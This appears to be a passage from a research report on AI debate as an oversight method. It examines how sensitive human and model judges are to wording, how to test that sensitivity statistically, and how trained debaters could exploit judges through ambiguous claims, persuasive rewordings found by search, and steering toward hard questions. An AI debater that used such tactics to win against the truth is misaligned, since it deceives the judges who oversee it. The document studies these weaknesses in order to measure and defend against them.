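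The jargon version comes closest to pure rewording, because its speeches followed the same plan of arguments as the plain version. But the model wrote them from scratch instead of editing the plain text, which could have changed their meaning. Screening the debates for quality and for their effect on model judges would not catch such a change.

Only about 74 people judged a debate with jargon in it, and the result is compatible with both no effect and a shift of 17 points. Detecting a true shift of 7.2 points with 80% probability would take about 340 judges. The experiment also doesn't show whether jargon is less persuasive than an extra reason, since the differences between the four styles could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.956).

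The data on individual texts are much more limited. Each manipulated version had four or five readers and each plain debate had 18, so the measured shift for one version has a standard error of about 26 points. That is too imprecise to show which version moved judges the most.

After giving their verdicts, judges said whether they had noticed a bias and on which side. The 88 who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. If noticing a style protects people from it, a warning would make judges less sensitive to it, and training would lead debaters to use styles that nobody notices. However, judges may instead have been more likely to call a side biased because they had just decided against it. Warning a random half of the judges beforehand would show which explanation is right.

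### What persuasion research says about wording

Persuasion researchers have long compared pairs of messages that differ in one respect, such as whether the writer uses a metaphor. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reanalysed 30 meta-analyses of such comparisons, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants. For each type of comparison, they calculated the average effect and a 95% prediction interval, the range where the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. It is usually much wider than a confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty about the average.

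The review gives effects as correlations. These convert roughly to shifts if we assume that opinions follow a bell curve, that judges are evenly divided, and that each judge decides for a side when their opinion is above the midpoint. Under these assumptions, the typical average effect in the review, a correlation of 0.10, corresponds to a shift of about 8 percentage points. The table converts five of the 30 comparisons this way.

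| What the message had more of | Average effect (points) | 95% prediction interval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Intense language | +1 | −16 to +19 |
| Rhetorical questions in place of statements | +5 | −8 to +18 |
| Metaphor | +6 | −10 to +21 |
| Strong arguments | +15 | −7 to +37 |
| Evidence | +18 | +3 to +33 |

The changes in the top three rows are the closest to rewording, although intense language can also make a claim stronger. Their average effects are small, and each prediction interval runs from a clear loss to a clear gain. The same metaphor might win over 15 judges in a hundred for one argument and lose five in a hundred for another. Of the 30 prediction intervals, 28 included effects in both directions.

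In the bottom two rows, the content of the message changes, and the average effects are much larger. This is reassuring because people should respond more to reasons than to phrasing. It also casts some doubt on whether the 11.1-point shift from padding in the detective-story debates is entirely an effect of wording, since part of it may be a fair response to the extra reason.

The prediction intervals for the three wording comparisons imply that true effects vary between studies with a standard deviation of about 6 or 7 points. The design with 24 debates assumed a standard deviation of 10 points between arguments and another 10 between paraphrases, or about 14 combined. If debates resemble these messages, that design would give more precise estimates than planned.

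The studies differ in topic, audience and method as well as wording, so wording alone may account for less than 6 points of the variation. O'Keefe and Hoeken also warn that the averages could be too high if studies with small effects were less likely to be included in the meta-analyses.

The review provides little evidence about L, because nobody in these studies searched for the most effective metaphor, as a debater might during training. It also has no measure of edit size, so even a precise effect from one of these studies would not give a ratio of effect to edit size.

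### Ambiguous wording in live debates

*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes trials in which people acted as both debaters and judges, often on physics questions. The dishonest debaters made an ambiguous statement early on, then later claimed to have meant whichever reading suited them. No fixed set of paraphrases would reveal this tactic.

Suppose Alice says, "Your passport rules out Bali." Bob shows that the passport will arrive before the flight. Alice replies that she meant the passport expires too soon after the trip, not that it would arrive late. Her original sentence fits both claims, so Bob has wasted a round refuting the wrong one.

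The remedy was cross-examination. The protocol saves a copy of the debater at each statement, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy has no record of which part of the argument the debate went on to examine, so it can't tailor its answer. If the answer conflicts with what the debater says later, the opponent can quote it to the judge.

Barnes and Christiano report no counts of verdicts, so their trials show that debaters use this tactic but not how much it changes judges' verdicts. They do point to two weaknesses in the usual edit experiment.

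Raters who check a paraphrase may accept an ambiguous one because the original meaning is among its possible readings. Asking them whether the new text could also mean something else would catch more ambiguous paraphrases.

The other weakness, that the opponent can't respond to the new wording, is harder to fix. Ambiguity helps a debater only after the opponent has replied, so an experiment that rewords one sentence and leaves the rest of the transcript unchanged might find no shift. For other edits, a fixed transcript could exaggerate the effect. In the detective-story debates, the opponent's speeches were the same whether or not the other side used jargon, so the opponent never had a chance to translate the jargon into plain words. A fixed transcript is right for measuring L, but to measure how much a debater gains from a wording, an experimenter would have to let the opponent answer it.

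The same trials suggest that small shifts can matter. Barnes and Christiano broke two honest arguments on physics problems into statements that a judge could assess. At the lowest level, the largest disagreement between the two sides was over whether a statement was about 100% or 96% likely to be true. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident for the honest side to win, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable. A rewording that lowered the judge's confidence by two or three points could reverse such a result, and an experiment with a standard error of 3.6 points would be unlikely to detect a shift that small.

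### Could researchers reuse existing debates?

Several recent trials tested whether debate makes human judges more accurate. None varied the wording of the arguments, but an experimenter could save a lot of work by using their transcripts.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims about the disease were true. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% before a debate to 70.1% after it. Judges completed an average of about nine debates each. They could question the two debaters in all three rounds, so each of the 448 debate sessions produced its own transcript, which no other judge read.

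These transcripts are hard to use in an edit experiment. A new judge would read answers to someone else's questions and might want to ask different ones. Every rewritten answer would also have to fit the question before it. Two transcripts about the same claim can't be used as an original and its edited version, because they contain different arguments.

The trial by Carro and colleagues is much better suited. It uses ten claims on each of ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote all the debates in advance. Each side makes three speeches of at most 100 words each. The two sides write each round's speeches simultaneously, so every debate exists in both speaking orders, giving 200 versions in total.

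Each participant read one debate. Among the 92 judges who were then asked about the same claim, accuracy rose from 41.3% (38 correct) to 57.6% (53 correct). Most of the other participants took part in group discussions, heard from a single adviser, or answered a question about a related claim. With 200 debates available, there was less than one judge per debate on average. Even if a few judges read the same transcript, their verdicts are therefore of little use for estimating the verdict probability on any one debate.

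| Trial | What each judge read | Readers per text | Range of arguments | Main obstacle to reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One prepared debate out of 68 | 4 or 5 (manipulated), 18 (plain) | 4 detective stories | Too few stories |
| Rahman and colleagues | About nine live debates | 1 | 121 claims about COVID-19 | Judges' questions shaped the transcripts |
| Carro and colleagues | One prepared debate out of 200 | Under 1 on average in the main condition | 100 claims on 10 topics | Claims on the same topic overlap |

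All three groups have released data and code. The detective-story debates would make a good pilot, though a full experiment would need more than four stories. An experimenter could already calculate the share of words that differ between the plain and jargon versions, and ask raters which jargon speeches keep the meaning of the plain ones.

The debates on science and technology could support a full experiment, but each judge should read at most one debate per topic. Carro and colleagues deliberately wrote the claims on each topic so that one belief would bear on all of them. For example, a judge who has read about American policy on supersonic airliners in the 1970s already knows that such aircraft existed, and so can tell whether other claims on that topic are true. With ten topics, each judge would read at most ten debates, which is no more than about 6,000 words, or 25 minutes at 240 words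 a minute.

The design in which 96 judges each read 24 debates needed 2,304 readings. If each judge read ten debates, the same number of readings would require about 230 judges. The experimenter could spread the readings over 48 of the 100 claims, write three paraphrases of one side's speeches for each claim, and use the existing reversed versions to balance the order. Rewording may have similar effects in debates on the same topic, so the estimate would probably be a little less precise than one from 48 unrelated debates.

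### Why accuracy says little about sensitivity to wording

Each debate in these trials had only one wording, so the results don't show whether a judge would have decided differently on another wording. Higher accuracy therefore doesn't show that judges respond to substance and not to phrasing.

The 57.6% accuracy after debate does not show how much verdicts depend on wording. The true side of every debate might have a 57.6% chance of winning a judge's verdict however the debaters phrase their case. Or every debate could have been worded in two equally likely ways, one giving the true side a 72.6% chance and the other 42.6%. Average accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second, the choice of wording moves the true side's chance by 30 percentage points and changes which side most judges would support.

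Accuracy close to 100% does limit sensitivity to wording, because it leaves verdicts little room to move. Suppose the wording of each debate is a random draw from everything the debaters might have written, and let a be the average accuracy. Between two such wordings, the probability of a correct verdict can differ by at most 2a(1 − a) on average. At 98% accuracy, the limit is about 4 points. At the 70.1% that Rahman and colleagues found, it is 42 points, and at 57.6% it is 49, which rules out almost nothing. The limit applies only to the average gap, so even at 98% accuracy a rare wording could have a large effect.

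Judges can also become more accurate without weighing the arguments at all. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reexamined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a correct answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they asked the model nothing. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. In their own experiment with 192 people, the model alone was right 75% of the time, compared with 69% for people who could question it.

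Someone who always defers to a model's answer is unaffected by how its argument is worded, and becomes more accurate whenever the model improves. Judges cannot simply defer in a debate, because the two debaters disagree, but they may use another shortcut, such as siding with whoever writes more clearly. If the debater with the true answer usually finds it easier to write clearly, this shortcut would raise accuracy in a trial. But judges would still be highly sensitive to wording, and a dishonest debater could exploit this by learning to write more clearly.

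## What have experiments with language-model judges shown, and can these judges stand in for people?

A language-model judge receives instructions about what to decide and the argument or answer to be judged. Researchers have reworded both, and often discuss the results together as "prompt sensitivity". In debate, the difference matters because debaters write the arguments but not the instructions. A debater can exploit a judge whose verdict depends on how the argument is worded. If the verdict changes when the judge is asked "Which answer is correct?" instead of "Who is right?", the judge is unreliable, but debaters can't exploit this.

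### Rewording the instructions

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, had 25 models judge 880 items, each under two differently worded instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The items stayed the same. Each model judged each item twice under each instruction, so the researchers could compare how often its verdicts agreed across wordings with how often they agreed when the wording was repeated.

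The difference between these two rates, called the loss of agreement, is the same as the flip-rate correction. If there are two possible verdicts, its square root gives the size of a typical shift.

| Task | Possible verdicts | Loss of agreement | Typical shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 5 | 0.181 | – |
| The same ratings, grouped as high or low | 2 | 0.074 | 27 |
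| Decide whether a statement is correct | 2 | 0.057 | 24 |
| Choose the better response | 2 | 0.045 | 21 |
| Choose the more relevant passage | 2 | 0.034 | 18 |

The large shifts in the last column come mostly from a small share of the items. Many of the models almost always gave the same verdict on repeated runs of the same prompt, so their verdict probabilities were close to 0 or 1. For such a model, a typical shift of 24 points means about 6% of verdicts reversed completely and the rest did not move.

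The coherence result also depends heavily on the five-point scale, which gives a verdict more ways to change. Grouping the ratings removed about 59% of the loss. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, Bellibatlu and colleagues could establish a practically meaningful loss (above 0.02) only for coherence and factual correctness.

They also point out that nobody independently checked whether the forty pairs of instructions ask for the same judgement. In an earlier version of the benchmark, which they withdrew, one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that correctly followed both instructions looked unstable.

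The software around a model can also change the result. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then inside an agent harness, a program that lets a model carry out longer tasks. The measured loss was 40% to 86% smaller in the harness, but the model had not become more stable. On coherence, its agreement with itself fell from 0.998 to 0.684. Random answers make a judge look less sensitive than it is. If half of its verdicts become coin tosses, a 20-point shift shrinks to 10 points, and the squared shift shrinks to a quarter.

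*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports a much larger effect. Five models judged items from 12 datasets under an original instruction and four rewordings. The study measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance and uses the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha. Agreement was 0.89 when the same instruction was repeated and averaged 0.40 when it was reworded, according to the study's main table, though the text reports a fall to 0.24.

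Kappa can be low even when few verdicts change, if one verdict is very common. For example, if two instructions each produce "yes" 95% of the time and agree on 93% of items, kappa is only 0.26. This effect probably doesn't explain the whole result, because the study found identical judgements on only 32% of items in its yes-or-no tasks.

The same study found that the similarity of two instructions, measured with embeddings, barely correlated with how well the resulting verdicts agreed (−0.11). All the instructions were very similar, which makes a relationship hard to detect. Still, experimenters should not assume that a smaller embedding distance means a smaller shift in verdicts.

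Weng and colleagues found smaller effects when they reworded a safety policy and kept the record of an AI agent's behaviour fixed. In four small models, rewordings that kept the policy's meaning changed up to 9.1% more verdicts than rerunning the original policy did. Moving exceptions to the front of the policy was the most disruptive edit for three of the four. Making the policy more lenient changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly all from unsafe to safe, so the models responded to its meaning. In a larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewordings that kept the meaning changed no more verdicts than reruns did. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous cases, which probably raised the rates for all the models.

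An experiment on arguments therefore needs identical instructions and software for the original and edited versions. Repeating the comparison with different sets of instructions would show whether the measured shift depends on a particular set.

### Rewording the judged text

The paraphrase test in *Auditing Failure Attribution* changed the text being judged. Each of its 285 records described 30 steps taken by an AI agent, and the judge had to find the faulty one. DeepSeek V4 Pro reworded the agent's reasoning at the faulty step or, as a control, at the step before it. The other steps, and all the agent's actions and observations, stayed the same.

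Rewording the faulty step changed GPT-4.1's accuracy by +1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to 4.9) and Claude Sonnet 5's by +0.35 points (−2.7 to 3.5). Individual answers changed much more than overall accuracy did.

| Judge | Step reworded | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Same answer as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Faulty step | 12 | 16 | 241 of 285 |
| GPT-4.1 | Step before | 15 | 10 | 248 of 285 |
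| Claude Sonnet 5 | Faulty step | 10 | 11 | 239 of 285 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Step before | 11 | 10 | 239 of 285 |

GPT-4.1 changed 44 answers (15%) when the faulty step was reworded. Sixteen changes corrected a mistake, twelve introduced one, and sixteen replaced one wrong step with another, so the number of correct answers rose by only four.

However, the 15% does not measure sensitivity to wording, because the study did not rerun the judges on unchanged records. In the control, which reworded the previous step, 13% of GPT-4.1's answers changed, which suggests that many of the changes had little to do with how the faulty step was worded. Because the control is an edit too, it can't show how often answers change when nothing is reworded. A judge choosing among 30 steps also has more ways to change its answer than one choosing between Alice and Bob.

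The same study shows that a judge can pass a paraphrase test and still be easy to mislead. The researchers fine-tuned two smaller models on records with known answers until the models found nearly every faulty step. Rewording then changed their accuracy by at most 0.7 points. But the models had learned to rely on a quirk of the records, in which the agent's written reasoning stopped at the fault. When the researchers left the faulty step unchanged but added plausible reasoning to the later steps, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points.

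Dev and colleagues tested material closer to a debate by having four models grade school students' persuasive essays from 1 to 6. The grades matched the target grade 60% of the time on average after paraphrasing, but only 37.5% of the time on exact copies of the originals, so the 60% figure is not evidence that the judges are fragile. On FORTRESS, a set of questions about security risks, the judges did better on exact copies (83%) than on paraphrases (57.5%).

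These scores combine disagreement with the target and sensitivity to wording, so neither comparison shows how far rewording moved the verdicts. The samples are also tiny, and with ten items one judge's score can have a standard error of 16 points. Dev and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

They also changed only the layout, for example by adding blank lines, and the essays scored lower than after paraphrasing. If models do respond to blank lines, an experimenter who measures edit size by the share of words changed has to keep the layout fixed.

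### A floor for model judges

*Jagged Judges* avoided paraphrases because they can subtly change the meaning. It tested the mechanical consistency of nine models on 14 judging tasks, using identical requests and changes that carried no information. Averaged over these tests, each model changed between 2% and 9% of its verdicts. The items were chosen to be difficult and borderline, so the rates may be lower on ordinary ones. Even so, a raw flip rate of 5% after an edit would be weak evidence that the wording mattered.

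Judges that were stable on these tests could still be persuaded to change their verdicts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most stable model, changing 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under ten rounds of pressure. When another model wrote new challenges in response to the judges' answers, the nine judges changed 62% to 91% of their verdicts. On tasks with a correct answer, about 70% of those changes were away from it.

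The challenges contained new arguments and false claims, so they changed the meaning. But they suggest that testing with a fixed set of edits will underestimate what an opponent can achieve by adapting to the judge.

### What makes models attractive as substitutes

Measuring the shifts from 1,000 edits, each with a standard error of about 3.5 points, would take about 400 verdicts per edited version, or 400,000 in total. At 750 words per debate, people would need more than 20,000 hours just to read the debates. The same reading comes to about 400 million tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for models. At the prices Dev and colleagues list, this would cost about $100 with Llama 4 Maverick or $1,000 with GPT-4o, plus the cost of the models' answers.

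A model also has no memory of earlier requests if each one starts a new conversation. The experimenter can ask for a verdict on the original and then on the edited version without the first verdict affecting the second, so the flip-rate correction works without a delay of several weeks.

But 400 verdicts from one model are not equivalent to verdicts from 400 people. How much a model's verdicts vary depends on its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. At temperature 0, the model may give the same verdict every time. In that case, an edit that reduces its support for Alice from strong to moderate produces no shift, while one that tips a close decision shifts the result by 100 points. Raising the temperature makes the verdicts vary more, but this variation has no particular connection to differences between people. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, agreement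 between repeated runs fell from a kappa of 0.89 near temperature 0 to 0.39 at 0.7.

Researchers could avoid collecting repeated answers by reading the probability of each verdict directly from the model, but *Jagged Judges* notes that many companies no longer provide these probabilities. A reasoning model's verdict also depends on the text it writes first.

A panel of different models is closer to a pool of judges, but its members tend to make the same mistakes. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite Kohli's estimate that nine leading models from seven families provided only about as much information as two independent votes. An experimenter who treated them as nine independent judges would be far too confident in the result.

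### Do people and models respond to the same edits?

No published study seems to have tested people and models on the same meaning-preserving edits of debate arguments and compared how much each edit shifted their verdicts. Existing comparisons tested other changes, and their results conflict on whether people or models are more stable.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* gave its reworded instructions to ten human annotators, who rated 650 items. Their kappa was 0.80, compared with 0.40 for the models, even though the human figure also includes disagreement between different people. However, the study normalised the human coefficients to a scale from 0 to 1, whereas kappa can normally be negative. If the models' scores were not rescaled in the same way, the gap would be smaller, since a rescaled 0.80 could correspond to an ordinary kappa of 0.60.

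People were less consistent than the best models in a test of answer order. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, asked judges to compare two answers, then swapped the answers' positions and asked again. People gave inconsistent verdicts on about 33% of pairs in complex tasks. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, were inconsistent in nearly a quarter of difficult cases. These rates include random changes in verdict as well as effects of order.

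In an earlier comparison, *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024), Chen and colleagues had people and language models judge edited answers and found that superficial changes could bias both. Some of the edits added material, such as fake references, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of rewording alone.

Even if people and models were equally sensitive on average, they might respond to different edits. Replacing "flammable" with "inflammable" could change many people's verdicts, while a model that treats the two words as synonyms may not react. Extra blank lines could affect a model but not people. Carro and colleagues found that debate corrected people's judgements but not those of weaker models, so people and models can also respond differently to whole arguments.

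A judge may also favour text from its own model family, though the persuasion tests in *Jagged Judges* give mixed evidence on this. As persuader, Claude Opus 4.6 changed 70% of its own verdicts and 47% of those from other companies' models. Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 19% of its own verdicts and 36% of those from other companies' models. But Grok-4.1 Reasoning's verdicts were the hardest to change overall, so the 19% figure need not mean that it was biased against its own text.

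An edit experiment can separate these explanations if several model families write the paraphrases and every family judges all of them. If one judge gives unusually high verdicts only to its own family's paraphrases, the experimenter can estimate that preference and remove it. Having a single outside model write all the paraphrases avoids obvious favouritism but leaves that model's style in every edit.

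### Letting models choose what people read

The evidence does not support using a model's sensitivity constant in place of people's. It is much easier to justify using models to search a large set of edits, then having people judge the most promising ones. Suppose the set contains 1,000 edits that people have already checked for meaning:

1. Several models from different families judge every original and edited version, under the same instructions.
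2. The experimenter corrects the shifts for noise and selects the 50 edits with the largest shifts in any of the models.
3. The experimenter draws another 50 edits at random from the remaining 950.
4. New human judges read all 100 edits and their originals, without knowing how the experimenter chose them.

Using the largest shift in any one model is safer than averaging across models, because an edit that shifts only one model's verdicts may still shift people's. The human judges should each read only one version of an argument, as in the mixed design.

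This screening can save people a lot of reading even if the models are poor substitutes for human judges. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 edits move human verdicts by at least 20 points, and the 50 edits the models select include only half of them. People would then find ten such edits by reading those 50, whereas 50 random edits would contain one on average.

The human verdicts on a selected edit also give a valid lower limit on L, regardless of how the models selected it, provided that the analysis allows for the number of edits tested. A poor selection wastes people's time and will probably make the limit lower than it could have been, but the limit is still valid. A small shift in the models' verdicts doesn't guarantee a small shift in people's.

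That is why people need to read the random sample. If 50 people read each version, the experiment requires 10,000 readings. If the true shifts vary by about 10 points within each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting an 8-point difference between the selected and random edits. The experimenter should count a human shift as positive when it goes in the direction the models predicted, and use a different original for each edit.

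The sample also lets researchers estimate the average over the whole set. Suppose human verdicts move 8 points in the predicted direction for the selected edits and 1 point for the random ones. The estimated average for all 1,000 edits is (50 × 8 + 950 × 1)/1,000, or 1.35 points. An unweighted average of the 100 edits that people read would be 4.5 points.

Liu and colleagues used a model to screen debates but did not give people a random sample of the ones it rejected, so their experiment can't show whether the screening worked.

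Even if none of the 50 random edits has a large effect, the largest shift remains somewhat uncertain. At 95% confidence, the models could still have missed about 55 edits that do have a large effect, and any one of them could determine L.

Model judges are also worth testing in their own right, because the original debate proposal would have them decide most debates. Debaters would then learn whatever wording sways the model, including wording that has no effect on people. An experimenter could save arguments from several stages of training, reword the winning ones plainly, and give both versions to the model and to people. If the plain rewording makes arguments lose much more often with the model but not with people, the debaters have probably learned to exploit the model.

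## How can a measured shift be checked against a protocol's tolerance?

A tolerance is an upper limit, so to show that judges meet it, an experiment must rule out larger shifts. An ordinary significance test only checks whether the data rule out a shift of zero. A small or noisy experiment can easily fail to rule out zero even when the true shift is large. For example, the jargon result in the detective-story debates was not significant, but it was compatible with a shift of 17 points.

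In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's solutions to coding and logic problems. They report that debate had no effect for two of their five pairs of models, where the judge's score changed by +1.4 points (p = 0.23) and −0.2 points (p = 0.93). If the estimates are roughly normal, the first p-value implies a standard error of about 1.2 points and a 95% interval from −0.9 to 3.7, so a gain of 3 points is still possible. The second estimate is probably less precise, with a standard error between 1.5 and 3 points, so its higher p-value isn't stronger evidence of no effect.

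### Fixing a margin in advance

Equivalence testing starts from the opposite assumption, that the shift is too large until the data show otherwise:

1. Before collecting any verdicts, choose a margin m, the largest shift that the protocol can accept.
2. Estimate the shift and its 90% confidence interval.
3. Conclude that the shift is within the margin only if the whole interval lies between −m and +m.

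This is the two one-sided tests procedure, which Lakens (2017) explains for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. One test rules out shifts of +m or more and the other shifts of −m or less, each with a 5% error rate. The true shift can't be beyond both limits at once, so the chance of wrongly passing is still at most 5%, even though the interval is 90%.

*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) adds a test for shifts that are too large. If the whole 95% interval lies beyond the margin, the experimenter concludes that the shift exceeds the margin. If neither condition holds, the result is inconclusive. The table applies this procedure to invented results with a margin of 5 points and evenly divided judges.

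| Judges per version | Measured shift | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +2 | −9.6 to 13.6 | No | Inconclusive |
| 2,165 | +2 | −0.5 to 4.5 | No | Yes |
| 20,000 | +2 | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 2,165 | +4 | 1.5 to 6.5 | Yes | Inconclusive |
| 2,165 | +9 | 6.5 to 11.5 | Yes | No |

The third row shows a harmless shift that a significance test would flag. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in English and Korean, reports real examples. Four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the differences were at most 4.8 points, well inside the benchmark's margin of 10.

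Researchers often don't set the margin in advance. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed language model performs as well as the original and found that none had a numerical margin fixed beforehand. An experimenter who has already seen the interval can always choose a margin that the result passes.

Reporting the end of the 90% interval farther from zero also helps designers of other protocols, who can compare it with their own margins. It is a valid 95% upper limit on the size of the shift. In the second row of the table, the limit is 4.5 points.

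### How many verdicts does a margin require?

Suppose the true shift is zero and the experimenter wants a 90% chance of passing.

1. The 90% interval extends 1.645 standard errors either side of the estimate, so the test passes only if the estimate is at least that far inside both limits.
2. An estimate centred on zero falls within 1.645 standard errors of zero 90% of the time.
3. The margin must therefore be at least 1.645 + 1.645 = 3.29 standard errors.
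4. With n evenly divided judges for each version, the standard error is √(0.5/n), which gives n = 5.41/m².

For a margin of 5 points, n is 5.41/0.05², or about 2,200 verdicts per version. For a margin of 1/600, it is about 2 million. Two of the margins in the table come from the earlier example, where the computation accepts a false argument with probability 0.20, leaving 13.3 points to be divided by K. Reading times assume 750-word debates and a reading speed of 240 words a minute.

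| Margin (points) | Where it comes from | Verdicts per version | Total reading time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.3 | False argument, K = 1 | 305 | 32 |
| 5 | Round figure | 2,165 | 225 |
| 1.7 | False argument, K = 8 | 19,480 | 2,000 |
| 0.17 | 1/600, from the published proof | 1.95 million | 200,000 |

An experiment can therefore reach a margin of 5 points on one edit with a few thousand judges, and about 2 points with a very large budget. A margin of a sixth of a point is not feasible, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply that limit to Alice's predictions, not to the effect of rewording.

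The numbers also hold only if the edit has no effect. Passing a 5-point test 90% of the time takes about 4,800 verdicts per version if the true shift is 2 points, and about 43,000 if it is 4 points. Singh gives a similar warning about compressed models, but his sample-size formula gives samples that are too small even when the true difference is zero. The formula accounts for the chance of failing only one of the two tests, although the result has to pass both. An experiment planned with it for 80% power would pass only about 60% of the time.

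Having the same judges read both versions reduces the number of judges needed. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) used 635 paired pass-or-fail verdicts to show that two systems' outputs were equivalent within 5 points. If 20% of human judges change their verdict between versions, the 5-point test needs 866 judges when each reads both, compared with 4,330 in separate groups. However, judges who remember their first verdict may repeat it, which makes the test easier to pass. If 40% do so, an edit that truly shifts verdicts by 6 points would pass about a third of the time, when it should pass at most 5% of the time. An equivalence test therefore needs different judges for each version.

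Careless judges cause the same problem, because random verdicts make every measured shift smaller. The experimenter can check for this by including edits that clearly weaken an argument, such as changing "won't arrive" to "might not arrive". If these edits don't move the verdicts, a small shift after a paraphrase is not reassuring.

For an average over many debates, the number of debates also matters. In the design with 24 debates, variation between debates and paraphrases alone gave a standard error of 2.4 points, but a margin of 5 points requires a standard error of 1.5. Under the same assumptions, reaching that would take at least 58 debates with unlimited judges, or 118 with 96 judges per debate.

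### What a debater gains by searching

Even a precise average can be the wrong number to compare with a tolerance. If the true shifts among paraphrases of one argument are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation τ, the set would pass any equivalence test on the average shift. But a debater trained to win will look for the paraphrases at the top of the distribution.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, give a simple formula for the expected largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution:

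(0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

If the shifts are normally distributed around zero with standard deviation τ, the best of 10 paraphrases gains about 1.5τ on average, and the best of 100 gains about 2.5τ. A real debater would have to guess which wording is best. If its guesses are also normally distributed and have correlation c with the true shifts, the wording it picks gains c times as much. The table uses τ = 10 points.

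| Wordings considered | Gain if the debater knows the true shifts (points) | Gain if c = 0.4 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 15 | 6 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 13 |

So a debater can gain 10 points from wordings whose average effect is zero, even if it guesses their effects fairly badly, and training would probably improve its guesses. τ would have to be below 2 points to keep the gain from the best of 100 wordings below 5 points however well the debater guesses.

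The bottom row is the least certain because it depends most on the assumption of a normal distribution. A few unusually persuasive wordings would make the gain larger. The gain could also be smaller, since an argument that already wins 80% of verdicts can't gain 32 points.

### Letting a model pick the wording

An adversarial arm measures this gain directly. It is an extra condition in the experiment, in which a model tries to find the wording that will win:

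1. For each argument, a language model writes 100 rewordings intended to persuade, under instructions to keep the claims, reasons and level of confidence the same.
2. A second model, trained on human verdicts about other arguments, picks the rewording that it expects to do best.
3. Raters who haven't seen the prediction check that the chosen text preserves the meaning. If it fails, they check the next best.
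4. New judges read either the original, the chosen rewording, or one picked at random from those that preserve the meaning.

Because the model's choice of wording is fixed before the new judges see it, the winner's curse does not inflate the measured gain. Comparing the chosen wording with the random one shows how much of the gain comes from the search.

The third step is essential because a model searching for the most persuasive text may well pick one of the few rewrites that change the meaning.

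*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes a similar search. The researchers used 56,283 conversations to train a model that predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, a chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted change. The method would need little change for debate, but the gains it produced don't estimate the effect of wording, because the replies could also differ in content.

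The experimenter should repeat the search with 10 and 1,000 candidates. If the gain keeps rising with the number of candidates, a debater that searches harder will probably gain more than the experiment measured. A debater from a training run would be a better test than a general-purpose model, because it has already learned what sways these judges.

### Which questions should the arguments come from?

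Irving distinguishes between measuring ε, the fraction of questions that people get wrong, on the questions people normally meet and measuring it on the questions that trained debaters end up putting to the judge. The two sets could be very different. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, debaters who learn to steer towards that 1% could make most of the judge's questions come from it.

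A sensitivity constant has the same weakness. Suppose one ordinary argument in 100 depends on a word that people often misread, like "inflammable", and judges' verdicts barely move when the others are reworded. A random sample of 100 ordinary arguments has a 37% chance of containing none that depend on such a word, and the experimenter would then report a small L. Trained debaters might use such words in half their arguments, and the reported constant would then be far too low for their debates, even with the same judges.

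The second source is easier to sample. An experimenter can save the questions and arguments that trained debaters produce and draw from them at random, whereas nobody has a complete list of the questions people normally meet. But this source changes during training. A constant measured after 10,000 training debates may not hold after 100,000, because the debaters have had more time to find difficult cases. The experimenter would need to repeat the measurement later in training and should report which version of the debaters each result covers.

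### Testing ρ-stability

To measure ρ, an experimenter leaves the wording alone and changes the answers to the subclaims.

Suppose Alice claims that Bali is out and gives three subclaims: the passport will arrive too late, the flights are full, and the trip can't be postponed. If the trip can't be postponed, either of the other two problems is enough to rule Bali out. The experimenter shows judges the subclaims with an answer to each, tells them to accept those answers, and asks whether Bali is out. Different judges get different answers:

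- If only the passport answer is reversed, Bali is still out because the flights are full.
- If only the flights answer is reversed, Bali is still out because of the passport.
- If only the postponement answer is reversed, Bali is possible.
- If the passport and flights answers are both reversed, Bali is possible.

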